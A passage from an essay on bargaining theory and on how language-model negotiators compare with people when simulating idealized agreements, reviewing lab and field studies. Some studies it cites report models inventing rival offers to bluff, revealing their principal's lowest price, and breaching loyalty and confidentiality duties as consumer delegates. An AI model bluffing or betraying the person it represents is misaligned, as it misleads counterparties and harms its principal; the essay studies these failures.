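|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous demand each | 25% | 72% |
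| Free exchange of proposals | 68% | 87% |

Only the 87% was statistically compatible with a full response.

If Anna and Ben exchanged proposals like these players, her fallback of 40 would give her about 64 of the 100 sacks, between the 50 she would get without leverage and the 70 she would get if the fallback counted fully. A modeller who used the Nash formula to infer her fallback from the 64 would wrongly conclude that she could grow only 28 sacks alone. A modeller who knew the fallback was 40 and used the formula to remove its effect would overcorrect, subtracting 20 sacks and leaving her with 44 to Ben's 56.

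The average also combines two kinds of deal. When players exchanged proposals and neither fallback was above half, 42% of agreements were exactly equal, and the rest followed the fallbacks more closely than the average does. A simulation that always gave Anna 64 might therefore match the average but reproduce very few of the deals.

A fairness norm could explain the weak response. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) showed that standard models of self-interest can't account for it, even with risk aversion, but that a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can. If a fairness norm is at work, real deals already contain some moral restraint, and a modeller who attributes them to leverage alone will remove part of what an idealized agreement should keep.

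But an equal split is also the easiest agreement for two strangers to find. This probably explains part of the pattern, since players responded much less to their fallbacks when they had only one chance to name compatible demands, and it is hard to see why being able to exchange proposals would make them care less about fairness. When Roberts-Gaal and colleagues asked people for the morally best division in a negotiation, the answers followed the bargaining models closely, so the players who settled for equal shares were not simply applying that judgment.

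Players were less likely to split equally when doing so would have cost one of them money. In those cases, only 8% of the agreements reached by exchanging proposals were equal. By contrast, in an older experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, which Anbarci and Feltovich describe, players bargained face to face and signed a joint record of their agreement, and many accepted equal splits that left them well below their fallbacks. People may be more reluctant to use their power in front of the person who loses by it, so the same correction would not suit both a deal between neighbors and one between anonymous traders.

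### Why worthwhile deals fail

The players in these experiments knew each other's fallbacks, but someone selling a piano knows only the lowest price she would take and has to guess the most a buyer would pay. Each has a reason to mislead the other, and Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no way of bargaining can fully overcome this.

Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one object. Each party knows what the object is worth to them and regards the other's value as a random draw from a known range. The two values are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap. Both parties are risk neutral, and either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose. Under these conditions, no procedure without an outside subsidy leads to a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

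The theorem covers every procedure because of the revelation principle. Whatever strategies two people would use in a negotiation, a mediator could ask them in confidence for their true values and play those strategies for them. If either person could gain by lying to the mediator, their strategy wasn't their best one. The proof therefore only has to show that no mediator can both get honest answers and arrange every worthwhile trade.

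A mediator could get honest answers by making sure that nobody's answer affects their own price. The buyer would pay the seller's stated value, and the seller would receive the buyer's. If the piano is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, in thousands of dollars, the buyer pays 0.5, the seller receives 0.7, and the mediator has to cover the 0.2 difference. When both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this shortfall averages 1/6, which equals the average gain from the trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other scheme could achieve the same result with a smaller subsidy.

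They also worked out the best result possible without a subsidy, and a simple game achieves it. The seller and the buyer each write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Chatterjee and Samuelson had found an equilibrium of this game in which both prices are linear in the parties' values. With c as the seller's value and v as the buyer's,

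seller's price = (2/3)c + 1/4

buyer's price = (2/3)v + 1/12

The seller's formula comes from weighing a better price against the risk of losing the sale. The buyer never offers more than 3/4. If the seller raises her price a slightly, she gains half the increase in every sale that still goes through, but she loses the buyers who had offered exactly a, and each of those sales was worth a − c to her. The buyer's offers are evenly spread, so the gain and the loss balance when

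(3/4 − a)/2 = a − c

Solving for a gives her formula, and the buyer's follows in the same way.

They trade only if the buyer's offer, (2/3)v + 1/12, is at least the seller's ask, (2/3)c + 1/4, so v must exceed c by at least 1/4. If the item is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55. They make no deal, although both would have gained from a price of 0.6.

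To find how much this costs, let g be the gap between the two values. Small gaps are more common than large ones, with a density of 1 − g. If every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be

∫₀¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/6

Starting the integral at 1/4 instead of 0 gives an expected gain of 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. The number of trades falls much further. The buyer values the piano more in half of all cases, but Crawford (2015) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* that the parties trade in only 9/32 of all cases, so the 44% of worthwhile trades with the least to gain fail.

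Private information also changes the terms of the deals that succeed. With full information, the Nash solution would set the price halfway between the buyer's and seller's values. In the equilibrium, the price is one third of the way from that midpoint toward 0.5, the middle of the whole range. If the piano is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.9 to the buyer, they trade at 0.63 rather than 0.7, and the buyer gets two thirds of the gain. The seller does worse because she has to set her price for a typical buyer, and this buyer values the piano unusually highly.

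All these figures assume that each party correctly anticipates how the other will bid. Crawford recalculates the game for people who reason less deeply, as experiments suggest many do when a game is new to them. If both parties assume the other's price is random, they bid too aggressively and trade only when the gap is at least 1/2, which happens in one case out of eight. If both expect the other to bid that aggressively, they become more accommodating, and a gap of 1/6 is enough. The same two people could therefore reach a deal or miss it depending on what they believe about each other, and contracts don't record those beliefs.

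The theorem assumes that a person's wealth has no effect on how much they would pay for the object. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption, and its later version finds that two parties can then trade efficiently if they are risk averse enough or if wealth matters enough. So a modeller can't assume that hidden values prevented some worthwhile deals in a particular market.

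### Used-car dealers

Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, measured these losses in the American wholesale used-car market, where dealers buy from other dealers, rental companies, banks and manufacturers. Each car first goes to auction with a secret minimum price. If the highest bid is below that minimum, the seller and the highest bidder exchange offers. Larsen had records of every offer in about 265,000 of these negotiations, including the ones that failed.

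The records don't show what a car was worth to either side, so Larsen estimated the buyers' values from the bidding in the auctions and the sellers' values from their responses to the auction price, which serves as the first offer. A seller who accepts it must value the car at no more than that price, and one who walks away must value it at least that highly. These responses give only a range for the sellers' values, so the results are ranges too.

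About 35% of the negotiations failed. In 17–24% of all negotiations, talks failed even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Because of these missed deals, buyers and sellers lost 17–23% of the possible gains on cars sold by dealers and 12–20% on cars sold by large institutions.

The piano example loses about 16% of the possible gains, close to these figures but for a different reason. Larsen calculated that the best possible procedure would have lost only about $9–59 to private information. Actual bargaining fell short of that procedure by $377–1,123 on dealers' cars and $223–834 on institutions' cars. He suggests that the dealers may have settled into wasteful bargaining habits, or that exchanging offers may itself be inefficient. The best possible procedure may also be unrealistic, since it requires everyone to know how the values are distributed.

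A researcher who fitted the piano model to this market might get the total loss about right but explain it wrongly. In *The losses from failed negotiations*, Larsen writes that nearly every empirical study of bargaining rules out such a loss by assuming that the parties reach a deal whenever both could gain from one. The Nash solution makes the same assumption.

### Feigned stubbornness

The piano seller who asks for 0.58 when she would take 0.5 is mildly posturing. A bolder bargainer might name a high price and pretend she will never lower it. The economists Abreu and Gul showed in 2000 why this can work. Suppose a few people really are obstinate and will never accept less than a certain share. An ordinary bargainer can demand the same share and refuse to budge, and the other side can't tell the difference. If both sides do this, each waits for the other to give in, and the longer they wait,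 the more likely each thinks it is that the other is one of the obstinate few.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested this theory in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2015) by adding obstinate bargainers to a laboratory game. Some ordinary participants imitated them, as the theory predicts, and others opened with demands low enough to accommodate an obstinate partner. But participants made aggressive demands more often, and had longer standoffs, than the theory predicts.

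This distortion is hard to detect from a contract, because a party that bluffs successfully can get the same terms as one with a better fallback. A history of offers would at least show the delay, but we would also expect a long delay if the stubborn party had been telling the truth.

### Believing one's own case

A negotiator can also take an unreasonable position sincerely. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the file of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 over a road accident. Participants who learned which side they were on before reading the file were less likely to settle than those who learned afterwards.

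Reading the file without knowing one's side is a small version of Rawls's veil of ignorance. The participants learned their sides before they negotiated, so they still bargained for themselves. The experiment therefore nearly isolates one effect of the veil, that people weigh the evidence before they have a stake in it.

The original study may have overstated the effect. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment under tighter laboratory control. Knowing one's role early reduced settlements again, but by much less. They regard the replication as successful, although their Bayesian analysis of the old and new evidence together puts most of the weight on no effect. The safest reading is that early knowledge of one's role probably does some harm, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

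In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried to remove the bias in a later experiment with the same lawsuit. They gave 49 pairs of business students half an hour to settle. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement, and a judge's decision applied if they never settled. Before negotiating, the students predicted the judge's award and earned a reward if their guess was close. They therefore had no reason to exaggerate, but the plaintiffs still predicted about $22,000 more than the defendants on average.

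Half of the pairs also had to list the weaknesses in their own case. This reduced the average difference in predictions to under $5,000, and only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The sample was small, and the instructions warned students that judges often disappoint people in their position, so the warning may explain part of the effect.

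Similar biases appear to affect longer disputes. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that strikes in a simulated labor negotiation lasted longer the more each side's idea of a fair outcome favored itself. The bias grew when participants had more background information about the dispute. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to people evaluating information selectively, and describes a field study that also found it among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

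These findings suggest that giving simulated parties full information and forbidding deception, as the ideal requires, may not remove this bias. Both sides of the lawsuit had the same 27 pages and knew it, but many still disagreed about what the pages implied. A modeller might also need to have the parties read the facts before assigning them roles, or ask each party to list the weaknesses in its own case.

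### Missing deals and missing people

All these influences also affect which negotiations get into a record of agreements. In the lawsuit experiment, the two sides' predictions were about $6,600 apart on average in the pairs that settled and $41,800 apart in those that didn't. A record of only the settlements would therefore make plaintiffs and defendants look much more reasonable than they were.

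In the piano example, the average gap between the two sides' values is 1/3 among all pairs who could gain from a trade, but 1/2 among those who do trade. A researcher who had records of only the completed sales would overestimate the average gain by half.

This matters for testing a simulation of an idealized agreement, because ideal conditions would often have produced a deal where the real ones did not. The seller and buyer with values of 0.5 and 0.7 should agree under full information, but they did not trade, so there is no real price to compare with the simulated one. The test would use only the pairs who agreed despite the real conditions, so even large errors in the other 44% of worthwhile trades would not change the simulation's score.

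Whether two parties reach a deal sometimes depends on a third person. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang studied employees who mediate used-car negotiations by telephone. They found that the best mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst, because they helped the parties agree faster. Two equally promising negotiations could therefore have different chances of appearing in a record of real deals because they had different mediators.

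People who took no part in the talks are a harder problem. Suppose two farms agree to divide a river's water and leave none for a village downstream. The agreement may be voluntary, well informed and free of bluffing, and it would be recorded as a success. A simulation that included everyone affected would reserve some water for the village, so it would do badly when tested against the farms' contract. Collecting more offers could bring failed negotiations into the record, but not the village's case, because nobody made the village an offer.

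### Which distortions can be corrected

Bargaining power is the easiest of these influences to correct for if researchers know the fallbacks. They should use the measured effect of fallbacks rather than assume the full Nash effect, and report a range, since the effect in the laboratory varied from 25% to 87% of the prediction. Researchers can sometimes measure power even when the parties' values are hidden. *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information* (Larsen and Zhang, 2021) compared what used-car traders received with what they could have expected from making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Buyers and sellers had similar power on average, but manufacturers selling cars had much more. The comparison doesn't establish how much of this power a fair agreement should reflect.

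Researchers can also estimate the effects of private information if they have data on the offers and the failed talks, but only for the market as a whole. Larsen can estimate roughly what share of failed negotiations should have succeeded. For most individual failures, though, he can't tell whether a deal was possible, let alone at what price. Such estimates could be used to test whether a simulation reaches agreement about as often as fully informed parties would, but not to check its terms case by case.

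Self-serving beliefs are easier to prevent than to correct. A researcher can run new negotiations in which people list their own weaknesses and compare the results with ordinary ones, but can't subtract the bias from a settlement signed ten years ago. The same is true of most posturing. The correction from 78–22 to 70–30 was possible only because somebody found out that Anna had invented the rival offer. If Ben had never learned of the lie, the record would have shown a landowner with a fallback of 56, and even a careful researcher would have used that false figure in the formula.

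## What language-model negotiators do when compared with people

Tuning a language model on recorded deals can teach it to reproduce terms that one side won by bluffing or by being able to wait. Research so far gives some support to this worry, but very little to the hope that an untuned model comes closer to an ideal agreement because it has no bills or deadlines of its own.

In negotiation research, an "untuned" model usually means a post-trained assistant with no further training for bargaining. Developers first train a base model to predict text, mostly written by people, and then post-train it to follow instructions and give correct answers.

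Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants to measure how well base models and their post-trained versions predict what people do. The base models predicted better in almost every comparison. The average differences were small (Cohen's d between 0.07 and 0.14, depending on the type of post-training), but they are growing. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Training on people's choices instead made one model, Centaur, better at predicting them, even in experiments it had not seen.

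So an untuned assistant will probably behave less like a person than a tuned one, even though no one has designed it to seek fair agreements. Binz and colleagues also found that telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details hardly improved its predictions about that individual. Adding a neighbor's age and schooling to the prompt therefore won't make a simulation much more like her. A record of what she has said about her house might help more, but Binz and colleagues didn't test that.

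### The broker in the Flemish talks

Van Mulders and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that tuning restores bargaining power. They simulated the talks that produced the Flemish government of 2019, a coalition of the N-VA (the largest partner), the centrist CD&V and the liberal Open Vld.

They started with Google's Gemma 3 and trained a separate version for each party. A language model turned passages from the party's 2019 manifesto into questions a voter might ask, each with two answers. One gave the party's position in the first person, and the other was noncommittal or argued from an opposing ideology. The first stage of training taught the model to give the party's answers. The second taught it to prefer them to the alternatives, because an ordinary assistant tends to return to neutrality when someone argues with it. During the talks, each agent could also retrieve up to five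 relevant passages from its party's manifesto.

For each of 22 policy topics, a broker collected the parties' positions and drafted an agreement over four rounds. The broker ran on the N-VA's tuned model and was instructed to be neutral and realistic. It also received every party's Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power that counts how many winning coalitions would lose their majority if the party left.

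In initial tests, an untuned broker favored moderate parties despite having the indices, while a party-tuned broker preserved the leverage the indices implied. Critics of testing against real deals would expect this.

But the evidence is thin. Van Mulders and colleagues report the comparison in one sentence, without figures. They tuned their models on manifestos, which record what parties ask for before they bargain, so the models never saw the terms of a real deal. The tuned broker was also the N-VA's own model, and the N-VA had the most votes, so a broker loyal to the party and one that respected voting power would both have favored it. A broker trained on Open Vld's manifesto could help separate the two explanations, but the researchers leave other kinds of broker to future work.

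The untuned broker wasn't close to an ideal either. Rawls would keep the parties' voting power out of the negotiation, but he wouldn't favor moderate parties instead. Someone who voted for a less moderate party could reasonably object to a broker that gave her party worse terms for that reason.

Van Mulders and colleagues then estimated how much each party had shaped the final text by having another language model, Qwen3.6, trace each provision to its source. A party earned three points for a proposal that was kept intact, two points for a proposal that was kept in a weaker form, and one point for contributing to a provision that merged several parties' ideas. The table compares the average result of three runs with the parties' seats.

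| Party | Share of the coalition's seats | Share of simulated influence |
|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| CD&V | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Open Vld | 22.9% | 28.2% |

In every run, the parties ranked in the same order by influence as by seats, which fits the idea that the tuned broker preserved leverage. But influence was more evenly spread than seats. The broker may have reduced the N-VA's advantage, or seat counts may overstate it. The three parties together held 70 of the parliament's 124 seats and needed 63 for a majority, so any one of them could have brought down the coalition by leaving. Nobody has scored the parties' influence on the real 2019 agreement in the same way, so we don't know whether the N-VA's simulated share of 40% is higher or lower than its real one.

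Qwen3.6 also compared the simulated provisions with the agreement the parties adopted. It classified 9.9% as fully present in the real agreement, 35.9% as partly present and 54.2% as absent. Of the provisions taken intact from a manifesto, 13.9% were fully present, compared with 4.0% of those the agents made up during the talks. Most of the absent provisions contained invented details such as budgets and deadlines. One set a target for education of 1.15% of national product, a target found in neither the manifestos nor the real agreement. A few contradicted what the parties had agreed, for example by strengthening an equality body that the real agreement wound down.

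These percentages measure how much of the simulated agreement also appeared in the real one. They don't measure how much of the real agreement the simulation missed, so a program that wrote down only a few safe promises could score well. Van Mulders and colleagues also didn't grade an agreement drafted by untuned models, so we can't tell from the figures whether tuning improved the match. It is also hard to tell how much the simulated bargaining contributed, as it was with POLCA, the earlier coalition study.

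### Training on real negotiators

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and bargain privately between moves, making promises they don't have to keep. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, trained three language models on 18,420 messages from people's games. They then compared how often models and people used eight tactics, such as apologizing, building rapport and discussing moves.

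Training brought the models closer to people, especially in apologies, compliments and rapport. They still differed in how often they reassured others or shared their own feelings. Li and colleagues measured only the style of the messages, so a model could have learned to apologize like a person without learning to demand more when in a stronger position. They also kept only messages from phases in which players gained territory, so a model would learn how successful players talk, which may not be how most players talk.

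Showing the pull directly would require training a model on deals with known fallbacks and checking whether the stronger party's share rises when the model negotiates new deals. None of these studies did that. Fallbacks affect the terms people agree to, so it would be surprising if a model that learned to accurately predict such deals ignored the fallbacks.

### Haggling over a house

If untuned models came closer to an ideal than people do, a simple negotiation with a known solution should show it. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used one in which a seller would accept no less than $225,000 for a house and a buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each knew only their own limit. If both value every dollar equally, the Nash bargaining solution is $230,000. The researchers took the human results from an earlier study and had four small OpenAI models, all since superseded,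 each play both sides 100 times.

| Negotiators | Median price |
|---|---|
| People | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 |
| GPT-o4-mini | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 |

People settled on the idealized price, while two of the models gave the buyer the entire gain. Tuning the models to match people would have moved them toward the ideal here. Real agreements can be a good guide when the parties have similar power and a fair split is easy to find.

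Language models playing sellers often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against instructions. When only the seller is candid, the buyer knows how low the price can go, so the two sides don't have full information in the ideal sense.

Shah and colleagues then varied the parties' power by describing, for example, a seller with many interested buyers or one who had to sell during a recession. When the models also had details about the house and recent sales nearby, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 with either seller, and GPT-4o-mini's was $225,000 with either. GPT-o4-mini, given the same details, got a higher price for the weak seller than for the strong one. Those details changed GPT-4.1-mini's median more than the seller's position did. Without them, its median was $225,000 in all six scenarios, and with them it ranged from $230,000 to about $234,000.

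Someone who wants to remove the parties' leverage, as Rawls did, still has to divide the $10,000 gain between them, and giving all of it to one side is about as far from an equal split as possible. A model can therefore ignore bargaining power without doing what Rawls wanted. The parties' stated limits also stayed the same in every scenario, so the Nash price was always $230,000.

The power scenarios have no human results for comparison, so they can't show that people would have responded more sensibly. The prompts may also explain part of the pattern, because both the strong and weak buyers' prompts gave $225,000 as the target. The models weren't reliably honest either. GPT-o4-mini invented alternative offers 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people, so a modeller can't prevent bluffing like Anna's just by leaving real deals out of the training.

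### Similar gains from different trades

A model can also match people's results while bargaining quite differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each color. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colors. Players took turns offering chips of one color for chips of another, and people kept their gains as real money.

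Two language models from 2024 played the same games among themselves, and so did "Bayesian agents", programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the other players might have and assumes they will accept any trade that benefits them. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, then removes any values that don't fit the others' responses.

In the version with three colors, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved 62%. The Bayesian agents did best, with 74–80% across the three versions of the game, although other players often rejected their offers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42–45%.

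GPT-4o bargained differently from people in a way that comparing only the totals might miss. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, sometimes at a loss to itself. Its partners were copies of the same model and accepted most of these offers. Qian and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's training on cooperative conversations may be one reason for these offers, and they warn that a tougher opponent could exploit the model.

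The human trades weren't ideal either. Suppose two players both value a green chip at 50 cents, but one values a blue chip at 20 cents and the other values it at 55. If the first player trades a blue chip for the second player's green one, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 5. This trade divides the gain unequally, even though trading one chip for one chip looks fair. The benchmark, which is the largest total gain that leaves nobody worse off, doesn't require an equal division either.

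### Samplers and solvers

Andric's distinction between "samplers" and "solvers" helps describe these differences. A sampler reproduces the range of things people might plausibly do, such as conceding late, misjudging their leverage or settling for an imperfect deal, while a solver looks for the best move. Qian's Bayesian agents are solvers, but forecasting next month's wage talks requires a sampler. A solver might suit a simulation of Gauthier's rational bargainers, though a model that imitates people poorly isn't necessarily good at finding the best agreement.

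Andric tested whether language models could serve as samplers in talks about a new regulation. Five agents representing an authority, companies and public interest groups had 15 turns to negotiate. On each turn, one agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave. The authority would decide anything they hadn't settled. A fixed rule classified the ending from the agents' final moves, counting it as an agreement if at least two parties kept conceding toward the end or if nearly everyone expressed support.

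With their standard prompts, models from four families failed to agree in 314 of 315 negotiations. Turning on a model's reasoning mode, which lets it think before it answers, did not change the outcomes. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 answered every turn with a counterproposal. DeepSeek V3.2's failure was harder to detect, because its conversations would have passed a check for being varied and lifelike. In talks about emergency power cuts, its agents softened their positions in 93% of the runs and no two runs followed the same path, but all 15 ended without agreement.

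The results changed when each agent kept a private notebook. Before every move, it updated short notes on its own and the others' concessions, the state of the talks, its opponents and the open issues. Agents with notebooks agreed in 141 of 180 runs. Giving agents a summary of who had softened their position didn't help, and neither did letting them think privately in any form they liked.

With the notebook, agents from two of the four families agreed in at least 13 of 15 runs in every scenario, nearly always by compromise. Andric regards this as implausible too, so the notebook may not have fixed the negotiators. The talks imitate an American procedure in which agencies negotiate rules with the affected parties, and that procedure reaches full consensus in only about a third of cases. Andric didn't have people negotiate the same scenarios, so this figure is only a rough guide to what they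 would have done.

One objection is that refusing to agree might have been sensible, since the authority would decide without penalty to anyone. Andric answers it with simple programs that don't use a language model. Programs that conceded more as time ran out agreed in 14 of 15 runs, but those that conceded only after somebody else did never agreed. These results show that agreement was possible, but not that it was in the parties' interests, because the scenarios assign no payoffs. We therefore can't tell whether the models missed agreements that fully informed, rational parties would have made.

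### Overlooking deals that help everyone

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, studied games in which that question has an answer. Three copies of a Qwen model each represented a group, with instructions to get it the best payoff. One asked for a plan, another chose the single plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. If anyone voted no, each group received its fallback. The table shows the payoffs in one game.

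| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer chose | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer chose the plan that gave its own group 77 points. Under that plan, the requesting group would have received 9 points less than its fallback, so its representative voted no and the proposer's group got 41. Either compromise would have left all three groups better off. The requested compromise is the Nash solution among these options, since the product of the groups' gains is 10 × 16 × 18 = 2,880, compared with 16 × 5 × 8 = 640 for the other compromise.

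Across 60 games, the groups reached an agreement that benefited everyone only 6 times. In a second version of the same games, the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, and the number rose to 31. Two of the four options in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have proposed one of them about half the time. The model therefore did about as well as chance with the extra figures and much worse without them, although it could have calculated them from the payoffs it already had.

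The proposers kept choosing plans that were bound to fail, even though a compromise would have left their own groups better off than the fallback. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem can't explain these failures, because each proposer knew everyone's payoffs. Nobody was bluffing either, and the representatives always voted for plans that helped their group and against plans that hurt it.

The voting rule also affected which deals passed. In an earlier set of games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 proposals passed by majority vote, each at one group's expense. When everyone had to agree, only two passed, and both benefited all three groups. Requiring unanimity, which is closer to the contractualist idea that everyone should be able to accept the terms, blocked deals that hurt a group, but the groups rarely reached an agreement that helped them. Ali tested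 no human players, who might have missed some of the same compromises.

Giving both sides more information doesn't reliably help either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate the sale of a car, including its price, color, warranty and delivery date. Some agents received a ranked list of what the other side cared about. Their written reasoning showed that they understood the list, but they often gave the other side what it wanted without asking for anything in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse.

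Informing both sides raised their combined score only from 1.10 to 1.15, where 1 is the best possible result for one party. The first price mentioned affected the final agreement much more than the parties' preferences did. A simulation may therefore end far from the bargain that well-informed people would strike, even if its prompt includes a sentence about full information. However, the agents had only a ranking of preferences, and exact figures might have helped them more.

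### No common starting point

Untuned models do better in some comparisons. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collects studies of models and people playing well-known games. In several studies, models divided money more equally than people did. In another, models with stronger reasoning came closer than people to the theoretical solution of the ultimatum game. But that solution is for a selfish player to offer almost nothing, so a model can't move toward both it and equality at once. Models have also been trained on a lot of text about these games, and an even split of money is weak evidence of what they would do with Anna's land.

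Newer models in a more realistic setting don't converge on a neutral split. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller, using nine models from three companies. The buyer knew more than the seller about demand for the product. Unlike Andric's agents, these agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, which may be partly because their prompts included the payoff formulas. The strongest models never accepted a contract that lost them money, while the weakest accepted one in 19.2% of negotiations.

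When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer received an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's, although all of them had the same kind of prompt. The models did respond to one source of bargaining power, which was how much each side would lose from delay. The prompts stated these losses, which accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that Liang and Xu could explain.

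Anna and Ben have 60 sacks to share beyond what Anna could grow alone. If the same shares applied to them, with Anna as the seller because she supplies the land, she would end up with 76 of the 100 sacks with OpenAI's models, 70 with Google's and 58 with Alibaba's. The 70 is exactly the Nash solution, so a modeller who had tried only Google's models might conclude that the simulation had found the ideal agreement.

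## Tests that need no matching agreement

Google's models would give Anna 70 of the 100 sacks, as the Nash formula does, but perhaps for reasons that have nothing to do with her land. Records of how real harvests were divided can't settle this, because real landowners may also get 70% for reasons unrelated to their land. A modeller can learn more by asking the real Anna and Ben whether the simulation has their interests right. The modeller can also look at what people agree to under fairer conditions, or think others would accept, and change the facts of the case to see whether the division changes.

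### Checking each party separately

A simulated agreement is unlikely to be right if the simulated parties misrepresent what the real ones want. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stand in for particular people and checked how well the models represented them.

The data came from discussions among groups of three to five people in the UK. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement for the group, each person wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues trained models on 1,332 of these discussions to write the critiques, and tested them on another 330 with different people and questions.

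They didn't require a model to write exactly what the person would have written, because much of the wording makes no difference to the group's decision. They judged a representative by the outcome instead:

gap = E[payoffs if the person takes part] − E[payoffs if the model takes part]

The payoffs measure how much each participant agrees with the final statement, and E is the average over the ways the discussion might go. A perfect representative has a gap of zero with every mediator the group might use.

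One participant supported a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave the country if it was too severe. The larger of the two trained models raised nearly the same objection. Without the training, it questioned whether the tax was needed. Estimated payoffs barely fell when trained models wrote every critique in a group, but fell significantly when untrained models did.

Models given only a person's demographic details did much worse than models also given what the person had written about other questions. This fits Binz and colleagues' finding about such details, and it suggests that a few of the neighbor's old emails would improve a simulation of her more than her demographic details would.

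But Jarrett and colleagues' models received each person's opinion on the question under discussion, which a simulation of the neighbor would not have. The participant who worried about the wealth tax had already said so in that opinion, so the model only had to recognize that the objection still applied to the draft. That is easier than working out what an absent person would object to.

The payoffs came from another model's estimates, not from the participants. Judging by outcomes can also hide mistakes. The mediator tended to disregard unusual critiques, so the final statement might be the same even if a model left out one person's unusual objection. In Scanlon's theory a single person's objection can rule out a principle, so a modeller following him should check the objections as well as the outcome.

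An agent can know what someone wants and still negotiate badly for them. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether agents bargaining for consumers over things like refunds and deposits met five duties that the law expects of a human agent, including loyalty, confidentiality and staying within one's authority. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty, and for the worst model 96% did. In one demonstration, one sentence revealing the consumer's limit eliminated everything the agent would have gained.

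Some of these duties don't suit an idealized negotiation. If both sides are supposed to have full information, revealing a limit isn't a fault. Loyalty still matters, because a simulated Ben who gives away sacks that the real Ben needs would spoil the result under any theory.

The people concerned could check their own agents, but they may not bother. Low, Duys and colleagues (*Habermolt*, 2026) ran a public website where AI agents joined debates on behalf of their users. Users could correct anything their agent had written, but only 8 of the 91 whose agents ran on the site ever revised an opinion. The other agents may still have been inaccurate. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns that helping to build such an agent may lead people to trust it too much.

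The agents on the site did not seem to represent their users very faithfully. Opinions within a debate were more alike when the agents wrote from memory (0.745 on a scale where 1 means identical) than when they first interviewed their users about the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that a simulation should be based on interviews about the decision at hand rather than on a general profile.

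Even a person's approval of her agent is limited evidence about an idealized agreement. In Dworkin's example, before he learned that his picture was valuable, he would have approved of an agent who sold it for $100. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that researchers usually grade AI representatives as delegates, who should vote as the person would, though they could also act as trustees, who serve the person's best interests. A simulation of a fully informed agreement has to predict what the person would want after learning the facts. Where possible, researchers should tell her the facts and ask again.

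### Agreements reached under better conditions

Experimenters can't put people behind a complete veil of ignorance, but they can hide people's future incomes from them. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) had groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland choose a principle for distributing income before anyone knew which income they would get.

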